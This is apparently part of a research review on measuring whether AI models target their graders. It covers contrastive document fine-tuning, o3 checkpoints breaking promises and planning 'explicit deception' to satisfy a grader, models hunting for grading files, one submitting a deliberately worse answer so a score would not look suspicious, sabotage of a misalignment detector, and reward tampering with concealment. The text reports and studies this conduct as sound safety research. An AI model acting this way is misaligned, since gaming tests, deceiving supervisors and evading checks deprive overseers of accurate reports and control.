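| Full reward is certain whatever the agent does | Has no reason to tamper | May tamper anyway | Behaves as it thinks the developers want |

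Mallen and Shlegeris call the second of these an "honest test" because the developers actually give the reward. The first needs a control because an obedient assistant may follow a new rule as an instruction rather than to get the reward. Developers can separate the two motives by telling the agent that the grader rewards something the developers do not want.

Turner's view would gain support if capable models that understood their reward channel and could safely alter it still did the task instead, even as training became longer and more varied. If Christiano's objection is right, reward-seeking will become more common with such training, especially where graders make mistakes that a model can predict.

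Cohen predicts, more specifically, that an agent will run small experiments on the reward channel. A coding agent might change a harmless line in two log files to see which one affects its score, even though this does not help with the task. The absence of open tampering would be only weak evidence against his argument. He expects an agent to avoid anything that looks bad while people can still shut it down, because it would lose all later reward if they did.

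## Measuring whether a trained system targets its evaluator

To test whether a model is pursuing its evaluator's approval, an experimenter has to create a situation where the evaluator's preferences conflict with the developers' wishes and see which the model follows. Observing good behaviour or cheating is not enough, because a model can behave well because it shares its developers' aims, or cheat from habit.

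Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change a model's beliefs about the preferences of its evaluator, which they call the grader. They measure reward-seeking by how much the model's behaviour changes in response.

### The limits of written reasoning

Models sometimes write that they are acting for their grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata shows that a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model (a copy saved towards the end of a training run) reasons that it should output an even number and answers 4.

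Transcripts in which a model reasons about its grader are evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it. On tests designed to bring out the behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any mention of grading. In other transcripts, the model makes so many guesses about the test's purpose that it is hard to tell which one led to the action. Penalising the reasoning can also teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, as Google's accidental Gemini run suggested.

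A model's internal activations can provide some evidence of whether it targets its evaluator. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic steered the activations away from the model's representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The Fable result is stronger evidence of targeting, since a model can be aware of its grader without acting on it.

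### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The procedure is called contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, and it has four steps:

1. The experimenters describe an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one option and another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model expands each authority's side into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
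3. One copy of the tested model trains on these documents by predicting the next piece of text, as in pretraining. A second copy trains on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the experimenters compare how often each copy chooses the first option.

If G is the grader, D the other authority and f the option, the gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

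where R is the rate at which a copy chooses f. Suppose, as an invented example, that f is the use of single quotation marks in Python code. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The documents cover only what each authority prefers. They never show an AI system acting on a preference, because the model could then imitate that system. Neither copy receives any reward for its choices.

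The method needs a second authority because a model may assume that different authorities want the same thing. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues used documents about one authority at a time. When the documents for a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership claimed that EU law preferred a certain coding style, the model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that cares only about its users could follow the grader's preference because it expects users to share it. If the documents also claim that users want the opposite, that expectation can no longer explain why the model follows the grader.

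In terms of causal influence diagrams, the experiment intervenes on the agent's model of its reward and leaves the real reward unchanged. This only approximates telling a fixed network about a new grader, because training on the documents changes the network's weights. The result applies to the original network only if the training changes the intended beliefs and nothing else that affects the choice.

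A gap in the grader's favour is evidence of copying in a broad sense, since the model produces what it expects the grader to score highly, but not of influence on the evaluator, because the choice of quotation marks does not change the grader.

### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They began with three neutral choices in Python: single or double quotation marks, building a list in one line or in a loop, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. Testing every pair of authorities in both directions for each choice required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

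Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew during training. For each gap, the estimated probability that it was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first rounded to 1.000. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. If training had only made the model more responsive to any authority in the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

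The increase varied across tests. It was clear on short Python problems, but on a coding task with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability of an increase against users was only 0.171. On a set of standard programming exercises, that probability ranged from 0.598 to 0.806, depending on the authority. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but suggest that some tasks may prompt less thought about grading or less recall of the documents.

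The next experiment uses honesty instead of coding style. The model has to complete a coding task with a restricted file-editing tool, but it can get the necessary permission only by promising a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then keep the promise and report failure, or break it and finish the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these preferences.

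| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Before training on any documents, it already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so believing that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise in most cases, against the supposed wishes of OpenAI's leadership. In one transcript, which the experimenters chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on passing tests, and planned what it called "explicit deception".

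The model's deception is aimed at the supervisor, who grants the permission but doesn't set the reward, so here too the model is doing what it believes the grader will reward. In a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap between the two beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

These figures may overstate how strongly grader beliefs affect honesty elsewhere, because the documents described situations much like the promise test. That similarity is a weaker explanation for the growth between the checkpoints, since both were trained on the same documents. We would also expect this growth if Christiano's objection to Turner is right.

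### Testing the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what an o3 checkpoint pursues, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose aims they had set. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. For example, when the grader's preference conflicted with the users', the grader-pleasing version had an 81-point gap on the choice between one-line lists and loops.

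The user-pleasing version was less successful, leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four coding tests. Højmark and colleagues blame that version's training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the extra training did move it towards users on every test. This explanation is reasonable, but it also shows that the gap can have the wrong sign when a model has learned its aim only weakly. Changes in the gap from one version of a model to another are more trustworthy than its absolute size.

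A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. During training, the models learned to edit the test files, which influences the evaluator. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour on the list-or-loop choice.

| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
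| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly and reasoned more openly about reward, which fits the larger increase. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught a broader tendency than one specific behavior.

The hackers' behaviour after the document training shows why a single "cheating rate" can mislead. The experimenters gave each model a set of tests that no honest program could pass, because two of them required different outputs for the same input. The gpt-oss-120b hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, no more than the original model did after the same document training. But it had largely moved from tampering to ordinary gaming: it got the impossible test to pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original, mostly by writing the contradictory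 answer into its program as a special case. The Kimi hacker still edited the test file in 13% of attempts, while its original never did.

### Rival explanations

The gap might grow only because later checkpoints recall the documents better. Every o3 checkpoint could state the grader's preference when asked directly, but the late ones mentioned it more often while working. On ten of the coding tests, among the answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the implanted facts rose from roughly 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled a preference correctly. The gap still grew, with an estimated probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. This control is weak, though, because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tests and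 none on several.

While working, the o3 checkpoints reasoned almost exclusively about the grader's preference rather than the other authority's. A model that remembers only that the grader likes single quotation marks is not knowingly defying anyone, and it may even assume that everyone likes them. The gap therefore measures both how readily the model thinks of the grader and how much weight it gives the grader's preference.

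Højmark and colleagues reply that a model's aims affect what it recalls. After training on the conflicting documents, their leadership-pleasing model gave EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time, compared with 100% in a separate run on the EU documents alone. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the one it thought the leadership would like. These results show that training on the documents can instill the belief and that a rival authority can suppress it, but not that an o3 checkpoint that wrote code in the grader's style had weighed the leadership's wishes. The promise transcript is better evidence of a deliberate choice because the model recalled both sides, but it is a single selected case.

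Graders may also be more closely associated with programming than company leaders or EU law are, so a model might think of them more often simply because it has become a better programmer. Højmark and colleagues suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they have not run this test. They point out that the gap also grew on tasks about matters such as disabling an oversight monitor, but this only partly answers the objection because those tasks still measured only code style. The falsified reports are stronger evidence against it because the behaviour measured there was dishonesty.

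Other controls were more straightforward:

- The growth remained when the experimenters compared answers with similar lengths of reasoning.
- It also remained when they used raw percentages instead of log-odds, the scale of their main analysis, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.
- The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was similar for all four authorities.
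- Five repeats of one experiment on a smaller model gave final rates between 82% and 86%. Any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more.

Fine-tuning might also change a model in ways unrelated to the implanted belief. Both copies go through matching training, so a general side effect should largely cancel out when the experimenters subtract one rate from the other. But the experimenters did not compare the original and fine-tuned models on a wide range of unrelated prompts, which would test for such effects directly.

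The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, an analyst could not easily tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had not had their intended effect.

A schemer and a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake both change their behaviour when the grader's preferences change, so even a perfect measurement of that change could not distinguish them. An experimenter might separate them by varying the model's beliefs about what a grader can do to it while keeping the grader's preferences the same.

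### Models that recognise the test

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far fewer resources. Højmark and colleagues also tried this, and their results show that a model's suspicions can spoil a measurement. The prompt version reliably detected when a model had been instructed to serve one authority above all others. It also showed both the early and the late o3 checkpoints leaning towards the grader. But it did not consistently show the late checkpoint leaning further, and in some versions of the prompt the early one had the larger gap.

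In their view, the most likely reason is that an explicit conflict between named authorities looks like a test to the model. In one transcript, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, raised the possibility that the stated grader preference was a trap. In another, a model followed the users on the grounds that graders would reward that. Its answer looked perfectly aligned, even though it was still seeking reward from an evaluator it assumed was behind the test.

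Small cues could reverse the result. When the user's message stated the conflict, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two pairings. When the experimenters added a short label suggesting that the task was about a "subtle bug", it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

This argument is partly circular. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to increase during training, and they distrust the prompt version partly because it did not find that increase. They acknowledge that several of the signals they examined fit either reading. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which could have reduced its gap in the prompt version regardless of how much it sought reward. The case for the document method therefore rests mainly on the models with known aims and on the controls.

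Implanting beliefs through documents removes the obvious cue, since the test prompt no longer mentions any conflict. To check whether models still doubted the implanted beliefs, Højmark and colleagues used automatic graders to scan about 80,000 answers, then read the most suspicious ones. They found one transcript in which a model considered that the information might be fake. The scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down. A more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been altered and hide the preferences the experimenters were looking for.

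### Searching for the grader

An agent that wants to satisfy its evaluator can benefit from learning how the evaluator works. In terms of the earlier graphical tests, the scoring rule has value of information. The o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts on reward-seeking tests where they could run commands, and the late checkpoint did so more often. The count includes cases where the model came across a grading file while exploring and then read it, so it doesn't establish an intention to cheat.

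Other systems have gone further. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents looked for information about how they were scored.

Gathering such information leaves the evaluator unchanged. It prepares the agent for copying or gaming, but a search alone doesn't show which the agent would choose. In a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Using the answers was gaming, and the deliberate errors were an attempt to influence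 what a human checker would conclude.

### Direct tests of tampering

An experimenter can also give an agent the means to change its reward and see whether it uses them. In 2024, Denison and co-authors at Anthropic trained language models on tasks that they could game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of these they also concealed the change. This was reward-function tampering, a direct form of influence on the evaluator. The experiment showed that training on gameable tasks can lead models to tamper even when they were not trained to do so. The rate is weak evidence about current systems because the experiment used older models and a specially built series of tasks.

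In 2025, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic found that training a model on overt reward hacking made it more likely to misbehave in unrelated situations. According to The Decoder, when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Sabotaging a detector is an attempt to influence an evaluator, whereas the hacks the model had learned in training were mostly gaming. A causal influence diagram of the original coding tasks would not predict the sabotage, because the detector did not affect the reward for those tasks.

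Further training on human feedback only partly solved the problem. The model appeared aligned in conversation but stayed misaligned when programming, so a chat-only test would have missed it. This fits Højmark and colleagues' view that reward-seeking depends on both the model and the kind of situation it is in. Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model then has less reason to treat the reward and its developers' wishes as opposed.

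Two gridworld studies from 2026 test tampering in much simpler agents, where the experimenter can calculate what an optimal agent would do. In Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for the task, it has three artificial "needs", for exploring, grasping and opening, which grow over time and which useful actions relieve. If hₖ is the level of need k, the total drive is

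D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and each step pays the amount by which D falls. The needs start at 0.5 each, so D starts at 0.75. The payments over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from them.

Metoyer then added an action that resets all needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the needs are an input to the reward function. An optimal agent would press the reset once or twice and still complete the task. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, such a plan earned at least 1.46 in total, about twice what an agent could get from its needs alone.

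The trained agents did not behave this way. Metoyer used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and counted how many training runs ended with an agent that reliably solved the task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) repeated the test with a reward that an automatic search had selected because it helped agents learn. The search had never included the reset action.

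| Task and reward | Runs solved without the reset | Runs solved with a free reset |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door, hand-designed needs | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Key, locked door and ball, hand-designed needs | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Key and door, needs selected by search | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The agents with the selected reward collected 0.637 per episode from their needs, out of a possible 0.640. Late in training they pressed the reset on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Their behaviour had stayed close to random, and the reset kept their needs satisfied. The standard REALab agents went straight for the reward blocks, but these agents mostly failed to learn the task once the reset had removed their need for it.

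An incentive analysis of these gridworlds would correctly show that the reset can raise the reward. It would not predict the main harm, the failure to learn the task, because the optimal policy tampers and still completes the task. A small penalty for pressing the reset fixed the learning problem. In the first study, only 3 of 20 runs solved the task with a penalty of 0.01 per press, but all 20 did with a penalty of 0.1. In 7 of those 20 runs, the agent still pressed the reset at least once per episode on average, so the larger penalty restored task performance without eliminating tampering.

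Metoyer concludes that selecting a reward in a given environment protects only against the failures that can occur there. Without the reset action, the reward found by search helped agents learn on every task Metoyer tried, but the weakness could not appear in those results. The evidence comes from small grids and one learning algorithm, so it doesn't show that language models would fail the same way.

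### What a lower cheating rate can show

Reports of current cheating rates vary. In June 2026, METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In December, Cawley relayed a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both could be true, because the newest models may have improved since the summer. A falling rate is welcome because users get fewer false results, but it is weaker evidence about what the models are aiming for.

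Cheating rates can fall because models have become more capable. In a hypothetical example, an older model cannot solve 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 40% of those, or 20 tasks. A newer model cannot solve 10 honestly and cheats on 40% of those, or 4 tasks. The cheating rate across all tasks falls from 20% to 4%, although the newer model is just as likely to cheat on a task it cannot solve honestly. If its cheating is also subtler, so that a monitor detects 50% of cases instead of 90%, the recorded rate falls from 18% to 2%.

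Experimenters can correct for ability by reporting how often a model cheats on tasks it cannot solve honestly. Impossible tests like those given to the Redwood models are useful for this because a model can pass them only by cheating. Correcting for detection is harder because it requires examples of cheating that the experimenters know about from another source, and these may be cruder than the newest models' cheating.

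Better rewards could also lower the rate of cheating. If developers close the loopholes in their training tasks and penalise the cheating they find, a model that aims to do the task will cheat less, and so will a model that targets the grader. The two would behave differently only where the second model believed that nobody was checking, or that the grader would reward something else. Cawley quotes the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher, which may well be right. But the absence of cheating on low-stakes tasks is weaker evidence that a model will behave well at higher stakes, because a reward-seeker might behave well on low-stakes tasks only while it expects good behaviour to score well.

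In the promise experiment, for example, when both o3 checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. An evaluator who saw only those figures would have judged the late checkpoint more trustworthy. But when both believed the opposite about the grader, the late checkpoint broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one.
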